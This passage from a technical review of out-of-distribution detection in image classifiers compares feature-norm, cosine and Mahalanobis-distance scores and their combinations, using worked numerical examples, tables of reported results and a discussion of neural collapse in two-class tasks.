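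Ding and colleagues don't test the formula on two-class tasks. With $K = 2$, $D(z)$ equals $|f_1 - f_2|/\|w_1 - w_2\|_2$, so the gap between the divided logits is always $\pm\|w_1 - w_2\|_2$. The loss is then the same for every correctly classified input, so it would give the encoder no gradient unless the code treats $D$ as a constant during training. LogitNorm doesn't have this problem, because the direction of a two-number logit vector can still change.

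### Training a norm gap directly

The methods above create a norm gap as a side effect. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, writes the gap into the loss, using synthetic outliers in place of real OOD images. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of ID feature vectors and shuffle each feature separately across the batch. Every synthetic vector then has realistic individual values in a combination that no image produced.
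2. For each synthetic vector, find its largest cosine $s$ with any class mean.
3. Set a target norm of $t = 0.2\,s^2\,r$, where $r$ is a running average of the ID norms.
4. Add two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. One is the squared difference between each synthetic vector's norm and its target, and the other penalises ID vectors shorter than $r$.

If $r$ is 10, a synthetic vector that points straight at a class mean gets a target of 2, one with a cosine of 0.5 gets 0.5, and one at right angles to every class gets 0. Abrahao varies the target with the angle to disturb the space near the classes less, because nearest-neighbour scores rely on that space.

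The idea came from an analysis of Outlier Exposure, an older method that trains on real images from outside the known classes. Abrahao measured each vector's distance from the overall feature mean in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The distances averaged 83.3% of the ID value for the Outlier Exposure images and 83.6% for real near-OOD images, and the two groups made similar angles with the class means. The outliers closest in angle to a class were the most useful. They made up less than half of the set, but training on them alone gave a near-OOD AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.941 for the whole set and 0.880 without outliers.

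On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, GEODE raised the AUROC of energy from 0.876 to 0.923 but lowered that of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.906 to 0.890. The trade-off was much larger in Abrahao's tests of PFS, a rival method that pushes outliers into directions the output layer ignores. PFS reached 0.938 with MSP but only 0.144 with nearest neighbours, far worse than chance. On CIFAR-100, where GEODE omits the penalty on short ID vectors because Abrahao found neural collapse too weak to support it, GEODE barely differed from ordinary training of the same length, with an energy AUROC of 0.823 against 0.820.

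### Harmful inside a distance, useful as a separate score

Müller and Hein improved detection by discarding the norm, while Haas and colleagues improved it by using the norm alone. These results are compatible because a short feature vector indicates an OOD input under a norm score, but an ID input under a raw Mahalanobis distance in a network like the SwinV2-B.

In the earlier made-up example, the OOD vector at 70% of its length points away from the class and has a norm of 31, compared with 50 for a typical ID vector. The raw distance accepts it because the short length offsets the unusual direction. After normalisation, the distance detects the unusual direction, and a separate norm score would detect the short length. Relying on the norm alone would fail for the doubled vector, which has a norm of 89. A norm score would rate it more familiar than any typical ID input, but both the raw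 and the normalised distance would reject it.

The effect of normalising at scoring time depends on how the network was trained. In many off-the-shelf models, length depends heavily on the class and on how much there is in the image to respond to, and natural OOD images can have longer vectors than ID ones. Normalised training, as in T2FNorm, instead makes ID vectors several times longer than OOD vectors, at least on small datasets. Normalising at scoring time greatly improved detection with the SwinV2-B, but when Regmi and colleagues did the same with T2FNorm, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, close to the 53.4% of ordinary training.

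Developers can measure how much the norms of ID feature vectors vary without any OOD data, and a wide spread suggests that normalising the vectors will help a Mahalanobis distance. They can't tell from the spread whether OOD vectors will be shorter or longer than ID ones, so they can't use it to decide whether a separate norm term should reward or penalise length.

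## Combining norm and distance in one score

A detector can score the direction and the norm of a feature vector separately and then combine the two scores. Researchers have multiplied them, taken a weighted sum, and trained a second classifier on them. Most replace the distance with a cosine or another measure that ignores the norm, so that the norm is counted only once.

### Products and quotients

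The maximum logit is already a product of this kind when the offsets are zero and the class weight vectors are equally long, because it then ranks inputs by the feature norm times the largest cosine with a class weight vector. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the norm from this product.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, kept both factors but measured the angle to the training images instead of the class weights:

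$$S_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \Big(\max_m \cos(z, z_m)\Big)\,\|z\|_2,$$

where $z_m$ is the feature vector of training image $m$. Their network learns without class labels, by contrastive training. This pulls together the feature vectors of altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images, and CSI also counts a rotated copy as a different image. The loss depends only on angles, yet ID vectors still became longer than OOD vectors. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to make copies of an image more nearly parallel. If the tips of two equally long vectors stay 1 apart, the angle between them is 11.5° at length 5 but only 5.7° at length 10.

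Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, divide the norm by a distance:

$$S_{\text{COD}}(x) = \frac{\|z\|_2}{\prod_B M_B(x)},$$

where $M_B(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in block $B$ of the network. They train the network with cosines as logits. With raw features from the last block, the distances of ID and OOD inputs overlapped heavily, so they normalise those features before computing the distance. The length of $z$ then counts only in the numerator.

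Their theoretical case for the norm is weak. They write a cosine logit as a fraction with the norm as its denominator, and the probability of a class, given that the input is ID, as a fraction with the probability of being ID as its denominator. From this they infer that the two denominators are proportional. But two fractions can be equal for every input while their denominators differ, as long as their numerators differ by the same factor. Their experiment supports the norm better. When they blended CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers, the norm tended to fall as the house number's share grew.

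For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the quotient reached an average AUROC of 0.996, against 0.951 for a Mahalanobis method tuned on OOD examples. The main comparison includes only the full quotient, so it doesn't show how much the norm contributed. Artificial noise also makes two of the six OOD sets easier to detect. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had introduced this noise into the widely used resized versions of LSUN (a set of scene photographs) and ImageNet. A score based only on image smoothness separated these versions from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.905, but its AUROCs fell to 0.441 and 0.528 on correctly resized versions.

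On ImageNet-30, which has 30 of ImageNet's classes, Noh and colleagues used training images rotated by 90 degrees as stand-in OOD data. The distances from the earlier blocks were no better than chance at detecting these images, so they kept only the last block. The quotient then averaged 0.925 over eight OOD sets. On the same sets, a classifier trained with CSI's method and scored by maximum softmax probability averaged 0.936.

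### Weighted sums

A product gives the developer no way to make the norm count for less. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the maximum logit apart and add its two factors with a weight $\lambda$:

$$S_{\text{DML}}(x) = \lambda\,\frac{\max_k \cos(z, w_k)}{m_{\cos}} + \frac{\|z\|_2}{m_{\text{norm}}},$$

where $m_{\cos}$ and $m_{\text{norm}}$ are the averages of the two parts on ID data.

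Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, start from neural collapse, in which the features of each class also line up with its weight vector once the overall feature mean $\mu_0$ is subtracted. Their score adds the L1 norm to a measure of this alignment:

$$S_{\text{NCI}}(x) = \|w_c\|_2\cos(w_c,\, z - \mu_0) + \alpha\|z\|_1,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class. Multiplying by $\|w_c\|_2$ lets classes with longer weight vectors accept a wider range of angles.

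They justify the norm term by the even spread of the class means in neural collapse, which requires ID features to lie some distance out. OOD data isn't used in training, so they argue that nothing pushes its features outward. This gives a reason to expect a gap but doesn't establish one, because the class means spread around the overall mean, while the norm measures distance from the origin, and nothing in the training loss keeps OOD features near either point.

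### Putting the parts on a common scale

Suppose the norms of ID inputs average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and their largest cosines average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the raw values were added, the cosine would barely affect the sum, because typical variation in the norm is a hundred times larger. Subtracting the ID average from each part and dividing by its ID standard deviation puts the two on the same scale. If the two parts are Gaussian and independent, a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs with a threshold of −1.64 on either standardised part alone or −2.33 on their sum.

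| Input | Norm | Cosine | Standardised norm | Standardised cosine | Sum | Norm times cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 0.66 | 0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 | 33.7 |
| B | 36 | 0.81 | −2.8 | 0.2 | −2.6 | 29.2 |
| C | 43 | 0.73 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −2.8 | 31.4 |
| D | 65 | 0.66 | 3.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 | 42.9 |
| Threshold | | | −1.64 | −1.64 | −2.33 | 32.2 |

If all four inputs are OOD, the norm alone misses A and the cosine alone misses B, but the sum catches both. It also catches C, whose norm and cosine are both slightly unusual, but not enough for either test to catch it alone. The sum misses D, which the cosine alone would catch, because D's unusually long vector offsets its unusual direction.

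The product misses A as well as D. If the norm is its average times $(1+a)$ and the cosine is its average times $(1+b)$, then for small deviations the product is approximately proportional to $1 + a + b$, so it adds *relative* deviations. ID norms here vary by 10% of their average and cosines by 6% of theirs, so the norm has more influence on the product.

Zhang and Xiang's scaling has the same property. They divide each part by its average, so with $\lambda = 1$ their sum ranks inputs almost exactly as the product does. Their score differs from the maximum logit mainly because $\lambda$ can be set to other values.

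Several experiments confirm that scale matters. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) adds an energy score, typically between 5 and 30, to a cosine. Over five networks, the raw sum had an average AUROC of 0.821. Standardising both parts raised it to 0.849, and rescaling each by its minimum and maximum raised it to 0.847. When Zhang and Xiang combined parts from two ImageNet networks, scaling raised the AUROC on texture images from 0.879 to 0.897. Tuning the weight afterwards added only 0.001.

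CSI needs scaling too, because its full score adds up results for four rotations of each image. Tack and colleagues divide each rotation's score by its training average. This raised the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.916 on ImageNet-30, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the averages were already similar.

### What a wrong weight or sign does

Let both parts be Gaussian and standardised on ID data. Suppose OOD inputs score lower by $a$ on the distance part and by $b$ on the norm, with the same spread as ID inputs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the parts and $v$ the weight on the norm, the sum has

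$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a + v b}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + v^2 + 2v\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The table takes a good distance score, $a = 2$, and an uncorrelated norm.

| Norm of OOD inputs | Weight on the norm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0.921 |
| Same as ID | 0.25 | 0.915 |
| Same as ID | 1 | 0.841 |
| Same as ID | 3 | 0.673 |
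| Shorter by one standard deviation | 1 | 0.933 |
| Shorter by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.943 |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 1 | 0.691 |

An uninformative norm adds only noise, and at equal weight it lowers the AUROC of a good distance score from 0.921 to 0.841. When OOD vectors are longer than ID ones, the norm term has the wrong sign and counteracts the distance term. Even a norm that carries some signal can lower the AUROC. If the two terms are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the norm helps only when $b$ is more than about 0.41 times $a$, which in this example requires the norm to have an AUROC of at least 0.72 by itself.

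If the developer knew $a$ and $b$, the best weight for uncorrelated parts would be $b/a$. Without OOD data, some methods fix the weights. Products and quotients have no weights to set, and Yang and colleagues add their standardised parts with equal weight. Noh and colleagues describe their quotient as free of hyperparameters, but its design fixes how much the norm counts. The logarithm of the quotient has one norm term and one distance term per block, so the norm counts for less as blocks are added.

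Zhang and Xiang choose $\lambda$, and Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$, by testing on images of random noise. This is risky because in Müller and Hein's ImageNet models, noise images tended to have short feature vectors, while NINCO images, which are harder to detect, often had long ones. Tuning on noise would then favor a norm term with the wrong sign for the NINCO images.

One of Liu and Qin's results fits this concern. In a ViT-B/16, adding the norm lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 29.8% to 28.8%, but raised it on NINCO from 30.7% to 33.8%. In a Swin v2, however, the norm term lowered FPR95 both on average, from 69.7% to 65.8%, and on NINCO, from 73.1% to 72.1%.

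### With the norm, without it, and the norm alone

Zhang and Xiang provide the clearest test of whether the norm helps, because they apply all the relevant scores to the same networks. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with three losses and either the usual logit layer or a cosine layer, which ignores feature length during training. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, and centre loss pulls each feature vector toward its class mean. The AUROCs are averages over six OOD sets.

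| Output layer, loss | Cosine alone | Norm alone | Product (maximum logit) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Ordinary, focal | 0.815 | 0.439 | 0.802 | 0.831 |
| Ordinary, centre | 0.790 | 0.649 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 0.841 | 0.764 | 0.825 | 0.853 |
| Cosine, focal | 0.909 | 0.699 | 0.834 | 0.894 |
| Cosine, centre | 0.774 | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.899 |

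With the ordinary output layer, the norm was a poor score and the product was usually slightly worse than the cosine alone. Zhang and Xiang conclude that the norm makes the maximum logit less effective. But the weighted sum in the last column also includes the norm, and it beat the cosine alone in five of the six networks. With the ordinary output layer, the product therefore did worse mostly because its weighting is fixed.

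The norm even helped in the network where it did worse than chance on its own. Its average there was 0.439, but it may still work on some OOD sets. The norm can also help if it tends to fall as the cosine rises among ID inputs, because their sum then varies less.

The exception is the cosine layer with focal loss, where adding the norm to the cosine lowered the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.894. The norm alone had an AUROC of 0.699, and by the Gaussian rule above it would have needed about 0.71 to improve the combined score at equal weight. The close match is partly luck, because the rule ignores correlation between the norm and the cosine, and Zhang and Xiang tuned the weight on noise.

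The weighted sum doesn't improve every measure. In the ordinary cross-entropy network, it had a higher average AUROC than the maximum logit but also a slightly higher FPR95, 74.0% compared with 73.1%. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K, it improved both, with AUROC rising from 0.866 to 0.873 and FPR95 falling from 61.2% to 54.7%.

The training method affected the results far more than the combination rule did. The cosine layer stops a network from lowering its loss by lengthening the features of easy images instead of improving on hard ones. Zhang and Xiang found that the norm worked best in networks whose classes were tightly clustered, and the cosine in networks whose class means lined up with the weight vectors. No single loss produced both the best norm and the best cosine, so their final method takes the cosine from a network trained with focal loss and the norm from one trained with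 centre loss.

On CIFAR-100, this pair reached an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.909 and 0.898 for its two parts. On ImageNet-1K, it reached 0.932, compared with 0.911 and 0.924. The pair requires twice as much training compute, and some of the gain may come simply from using two networks.

Two other groups isolated the norm. Tack and colleagues trained on one class at a time and treated the remaining classes as OOD, while Liu and Qin used a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

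| ID data | Other part | Without the norm | Norm alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | Cosine to nearest training image | 0.901 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| One group of CIFAR-100 classes | Cosine to nearest training image | 0.866 | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| One class of ImageNet-30 | Cosine to nearest training image | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| ImageNet-1K | Alignment with class weights | 0.844 | 0.789 | 0.886 |
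| ImageNet-1K | Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.864 |

In the CSI networks, the norm performed better than the cosine, and adding the cosine improved the result by about one point or less. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the norm performed worse than either of the other two scores but still added about four points to each. The nearest-neighbour figure is somewhat inflated because Liu and Qin report the best result from four weights.

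The type of norm also mattered in the ResNet-50. On NINCO, the alignment score had an AUROC of 0.802 by itself. Adding the L1 norm raised it to 0.835, and adding the L2 norm raised it to 0.814. Adding the largest activation did not improve it.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a ResNet-18 had the same average AUROC, 0.905, with or without the L1 norm. Liu and Qin explain that ID features cluster strongly in this network, so alignment works well alone, and that the L1 norm fails to separate the OOD inputs. Park and colleagues' ResNet-18, which was trained for longer, didn't have this problem.

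### Learning the combination

A weighted sum can't reject vectors that are too short and vectors that are too long at the same time. A second classifier can, if its decision boundary is allowed to curve. Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples. Its inputs are the feature norm and the cosines of three angles:

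$$S_{\text{SVM}}(x) = g\big(\cos\alpha,\; \max_i\cos\beta_i,\; \cos\gamma,\; \|z\|_2\big).$$

The function $g$ estimates the probability that the input is ID. The angle $\gamma$ lies between the output of the last convolutional layer and the subspace spanned by the next layer's weights, so it is small when the next layer preserves most of the vector. The other two angles compare the resulting features with class centres that Zhu and He fix before training. They rescale all four of $g$'s inputs to a common range before applying it.

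For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with resized LSUN as OOD data, FPR95 was 17.8% for the norm alone and 11.2% for $\cos\gamma$ alone. Combining the measurements with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, lowered it to 9.0%, while the support vector machine with a curved boundary lowered it to 0.05%. Most of the gain therefore came from the shape of the boundary rather than from combining measurements. A curved boundary could reject input D in the earlier example, which lies outside the normal range on both measures.

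Learning such a boundary requires OOD examples. Zhu and He use resized ImageNet images, though they describe the method as needing no tuning for a specific OOD set. Using resized LSUN instead hardly changed the results, but both sets contain the resizing noise that Tack and colleagues found, so the support vector machine may have learned to recognise that noise. But it also did very well on house numbers, which don't come from those faulty files, with an FPR95 of 0.12%. The CIFAR-10 tests don't include CIFAR-100, a harder near-OOD set, so they don't show how well the learned boundary works on it.

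### Two scores from one feature vector

Some combined scores have no separate norm term. NNGuide (2023) multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to its nearest training features, so it still depends on the feature norm through the energy. COMBOOD (2024) adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance.

Yang and colleagues object that both methods compute their two parts from the same feature vector, so a poor representation makes both worse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as OOD data, NNGuide's two parts had a correlation of 0.75. Under the Gaussian formula, a higher correlation means a smaller gain from combining the parts. Two parts that each have an AUROC of 0.760 reach 0.841 together if they are uncorrelated, 0.810 with a correlation of 0.3, and 0.775 with a correlation of 0.75.

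Their remedy is to split the feature vector. Let $c$ be the predicted class. One part of $z$ lies along the class weight vector $w_c$ and determines the logit of that class, and the other is the remainder:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{w_c\cdot z}{\|w_c\|_2^2}\,w_c, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel.$$

For each class they average the remainders of its training images to get a typical direction $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$. The score adds the energy to the cosine between the input's remainder and that direction, after standardising both:

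$$S_{\text{CORE}}(x) = \frac{S_{\text{E}}(x) - m_E}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\cos\big(z_\perp, \mu_\perp^{(c)}\big) - m_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

With $w_c = (2, 0, 0)$, the vectors (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) have the same norm and the same logit for class $c$, which is 6. Their remainders are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If the typical remainder points along the second axis, its cosine is 1 with the first remainder and 0 with the second. Doubling either vector changes the energy but not this cosine. In CORE, length therefore affects the confidence part of the score but not the part that tests for class membership.

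Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two CIFAR-100 networks and three ImageNet networks, each with eight OOD sets. For ImageNet, they fitted every method's statistics on only about 13 training images per class.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
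| Remainder cosine | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 | 0.813 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |
| NNGuide | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| COMBOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| Mahalanobis on normalised features | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |

CORE beat both of its parts in every network. But the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, a single score with no norm term, also had a higher average than NNGuide and COMBOOD. On the ViT, it came within 0.002 of CORE.

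The evidence that shared features cause the failures is weaker. COMBOOD did badly on the ViT largely because it had too few training images. With the full training set, its AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.837, compared with 0.851 for CORE. On CIFAR-100, where every method had all the training data, COMBOOD was clearly the best. Much of its lead came from images of house numbers and the scene datasets iSUN and resized LSUN. If this is the faulty version of LSUN, resizing noise may explain part of the lead. On the near-OOD sets for the ResNet-18, COMBOOD and CORE were within about a point of each other.

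Splitting a vector into two perpendicular parts doesn't make the two scores independent either, because the energy includes the logits of all classes and the remainder contributes to every logit except that of the predicted class. The correlation between the scores on ID data ranged from 0.06 in the Swin-B to 0.49 in the WideResNet. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's weaker ranking on the WideResNet to the high correlation, yet CORE's gain over the better of its two parts was largest on that network, at 3.6 points. The two parts were almost equally good there, and the Gaussian formula favours equal weights in that case.

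The two parts of a combined score can also complement each other when both are computed from the whole feature vector. Liu and Qin's alignment score and norm both use the whole vector, and together they gained about four points on an ImageNet ResNet-50. A vector's length and direction are separate properties, so their errors need not coincide.

Yang and colleagues describe their sum as a rule that flags an input if *either* part is abnormal. Strictly, such a rule would take the lower of the two standardised scores, because a high score in a sum can offset a low one, as with input D. A smoothed version of the lower score did slightly worse than the sum, with an average AUROC of 0.838 against 0.849. Taking the higher score, which flags an input only if both parts are abnormal, gave 0.827. The exact weights mattered little, as the average stayed at 0.841 or above when the energy had between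 30% and 70% of the total weight.

CORE was less effective on OOD images that closely resembled the training classes. When the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, CORE's AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.792 for energy alone and 0.795 for NNGuide. Yang and colleagues explain that the remainders of such images point in much the same directions as the remainders of ID images.

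## What changes when there are only two classes

The means of two classes differ along a single direction in feature space, while the means of a hundred classes can differ along up to 99. The other directions still contribute to a feature vector's norm and to its distance from the classes. A norm term can therefore measure something different in a two-class task than in a many-class task.

### Neural collapse and the class-mean subspace

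Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already labels nearly every training image correctly. Across three types of network and seven image datasets, they found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

1. The features of each class gather at its class mean.
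2. The class means, measured from the overall mean $\mu_0$, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible.
3. The weight vectors of the output layer line up with these centred means.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

After the second change, the cosine between any two centred means is $-1/(K-1)$. If the classes are equally large, the centred means also add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and together they span at most $K-1$ directions. These directions form the class-mean subspace. With 512 features, the geometry is:

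| Classes | Cosine between centred means | Angle | Dimensions of the class-mean subspace | Dimensions outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 1 | 511 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° | 9 | 503 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 90.6° | 99 | 413 |

With two equally large classes, the second change is trivial because the overall mean lies midway between the class means. The centred means are therefore equally long and point in opposite directions even before training. The other changes are still nontrivial predictions for two classes, but all seven datasets had at least ten classes.

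The two weight vectors become opposite because weight decay shrinks their sum, $w_1 + w_2$, toward zero, and the cross-entropy loss never changes this sum. For each training example, the gradients of the loss with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

The calculations below assume that all class means have the same length and, for two classes, that the two means are exactly opposite each other, as are the two weight vectors. Features of new images follow this pattern only roughly.

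### Three logit scores become one

Let $w_1 = w$, $w_2 = -w$ and $a = w \cdot z$. Without offsets, the logits are $a$ and $-a$, and the three baseline scores are

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|a|}}, \qquad S_{\text{ML}} = |a|, \qquad S_{\text{E}} = |a| + \log\left(1 + e^{-2|a|}\right).$$

All three scores increase with $|a|$, so they rank any set of inputs the same way and have the same AUROC and FPR95. Liu and colleagues' reason for preferring energy doesn't apply here, since $|a|$ can be recovered from the maximum softmax probability.

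Fixed offsets don't break the equivalence, because the two logits still have the same sum for every input. The equivalence breaks if $w_1 + w_2$ isn't zero, so a clear difference between MSP and energy on a two-class model suggests that its weight vectors aren't opposite. Rounding can also cause a small difference, because in 32-bit arithmetic MSP becomes exactly 1 once $|a|$ exceeds about 9, which creates ties.

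With three classes, the scores can already disagree completely. Each of these inputs has logits that add up to zero, yet each score prefers a different one:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1.5, −1.5) | **0.98** | 3.0 | 3.02 |
| (4, 2, −6) | 0.88 | **4.0** | 4.13 |
| (3.8, 3.8, −7.6) | 0.50 | 3.8 | **4.49** |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) reports the same kind of disagreement in real many-class networks. The best score was MSP in a ResNet-50d, energy in a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit in a Swin Transformer.

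In a two-class task, switching between MSP, maximum logit and energy can't fix a weakness they share, such as high confidence in points far beyond a class mean. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) presents this as a fault of MSP in an example with two Gaussian classes, but the maximum logit and energy of a linear classifier also keep rising as points move farther past the mean.

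Their remedy, GEM, applies the energy formula to Mahalanobis distances instead of logits:

$$S_{\text{GEM}}(x) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\frac12 M_k(z)}.$$

If the classes are Gaussian, equally common and share a covariance, this score is the logarithm of the density of $z$ plus a constant. It exceeds $-\frac12 \min_k M_k(z)$ by at most $\log K$, or 0.69 for two classes, so it behaves much like the ordinary Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-100, both scores had an FPR95 of 57.0%, compared with 73.6% for energy. On CIFAR-10, energy did better, with 33.0% compared with about 37% for the other two.

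### Directions the output layer ignores

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines differences between feature vectors that the energy score does not detect. If two feature vectors differ by $\delta$ and $W\delta = 0$, they have the same logits and the same energy, however long $\delta$ is. These differences form the null space of $W$, whose dimension is the number of features minus the rank of $W$. With 512 features and fully collapsed weights, the null space has 511 dimensions for two classes and 413 for a hundred.

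Some of the remaining directions barely affect the logits either. For a difference $\delta$ orthogonal to the null space, the logits change by at least $\|\delta\|_2$ times the smallest singular value of $W$. If that value is small, a large move in feature space can leave the energy almost unchanged.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried two remedies on methods that already train on synthetic outliers. One is an extra linear layer that shrinks the feature vector before the output layer, and the other is a penalty on small singular values. On CIFAR-10, reducing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered average FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2%. Reducing the features to ten without the penalty raised FPR95 to 37.6% and cut classification accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-100, reducing 512 features to 100 lowered FPR95 from 51.0% to 42.8%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same reduction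 with the penalty lowered FPR95 from 39.3% to 36.5%, but the penalty alone raised it to about 65%.

The extra layer removes the null space only for the lower-dimensional features. The two linear layers together still have a rank of at most $K$, so the null space for the encoder's original features is at least as large as before. The improvement must come from how the extra layer changes training.

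Isaac-Medina and colleagues didn't test two-class tasks, and neither remedy carries over easily to them. Shrinking the features to one or two numbers would leave little information for a distance score. The penalty is the reciprocal of the smallest singular value, which is zero when the two weight vectors are opposite. The penalty would then be infinite, so training with it would have to push the vectors away from exactly opposite directions.

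### Off-axis activity raises both norm and distance

Distance scores do register the directions that the logits ignore, and so does the norm. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along the class axis, with class means $m u$ and $-m u$. Split the feature vector into $z = c\,u + r$, where $r$ is at right angles to $u$. Then

$$\|z\|_2^2 = c^2 + \|r\|_2^2, \qquad \min_k \|z - \mu_k\|_2^2 = (|c| - m)^2 + \|r\|_2^2.$$

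The size of $c$ measures the classifier's confidence, since $|a| = \|w\|_2\,|c|$. The off-axis part $\|r\|_2^2$ adds equally to the squared norm and the squared distance, even though a larger norm counts as evidence that the input is familiar and a larger distance as evidence that it is unfamiliar.

If a detector adds the squared norm to the negated squared distance with equal weight, the two contributions cancel. This holds for any number of class means of equal length $m$. Expanding the squared distance gives

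$$\|z - \mu_k\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 - 2\mu_k \cdot z + m^2,$$

and subtracting the smallest of these from the squared norm leaves

$$\|z\|_2^2 - \min_k \|z - \mu_k\|_2^2 = 2\max_k \mu_k \cdot z - m^2.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the dot products with the class means, so it discards everything outside their span. In a collapsed network without offsets, those dot products are proportional to the logits. The equal-weight sum therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum logit. With two classes, MSP and energy also give this order.

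Take the means (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0), and let $v$ be the weight on the squared norm:

| Input | Squared norm | Squared distance | Score, $v = 0.5$ | Score, $v = 1$ | Score, $v = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, (4, 0, 0.5) | 16.25 | 0.25 | 7.9 | 16 | 24.1 |
| OOD, off-axis, (4, 5, 0) | 41 | 25 | −4.5 | 16 | 36.5 |
| OOD, weak, (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 12.25 | −12.1 | −12 | −11.9 |

The off-axis OOD point's squared distance from the nearest mean is a hundred times the ID point's, yet both points score 16 when norm and distance are weighted equally. Distance alone would distinguish them. The weak OOD point is easy to detect either way, because it has a small norm and is far from the means.

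The off-axis part contributes $-(1-v)\|r\|_2^2$ to the score, so off-axis activity lowers the score when $v < 1$ and raises it when $v > 1$. As $v$ increases toward 1, the norm term gradually limits detection, and at equal weight ($v = 1$) the score contains no off-axis information.

The cancellation is exact only when the norm and the distance are both squared Euclidean lengths on the same scale. With unsquared lengths, the norm minus the distance is 3.5 for the ID point and 1.4 for the off-axis point, so some of the difference between the points remains. With a Mahalanobis distance, an off-axis variance of 0.25 would turn the squared deviation of 25 into 100, and the squared norm would cancel only a quarter of it. The less the ID features vary in a direction, the smaller the share the norm can cancel there.

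The origin also matters, because detectors usually measure the norm from zero, not from $\mu_0$. ReLU features can't be negative, so the two class means can't point in opposite directions from zero. They might be (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), which span two directions. The equal-weight sum still discards the third direction, so (4, 0, 5) and (4, 0, 0.5) get the same score.

*EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of origin can affect a real detector's performance. Its detector adds the entropy of the softmax probabilities to the angle between a feature vector and the main ID directions, with the angle measured from a point where all logits are zero. Using the overall feature mean as the origin instead lowered the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks from 0.927 to 0.904.

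### A third class can make matters worse

Three class means of length 4 along the three axes, (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), span the whole space, so the equal-weight sum no longer discards any direction. The ID point (4, 0, 0.5) still scores 16, but the OOD point (4, 5, 0) is now closest to the second mean, at a squared distance of 17, and scores $41 - 17 = 24$. The sum therefore ranks the OOD point as more familiar than the ID point, although they were tied when there were only two classes.

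When there are more classes, a direction that two classes left unused becomes evidence for a known class. An image with strong features of two known classes might produce a feature vector in that direction.

If the features stay the same, adding a class mean with the same length as the others can't lower any input's equal-weight score, because the score uses the largest dot product. It also can't increase the distance to the nearest mean. So if more classes make OOD inputs easier to detect, it must be because training with more classes changes the features.

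### Class count with everything else held fixed

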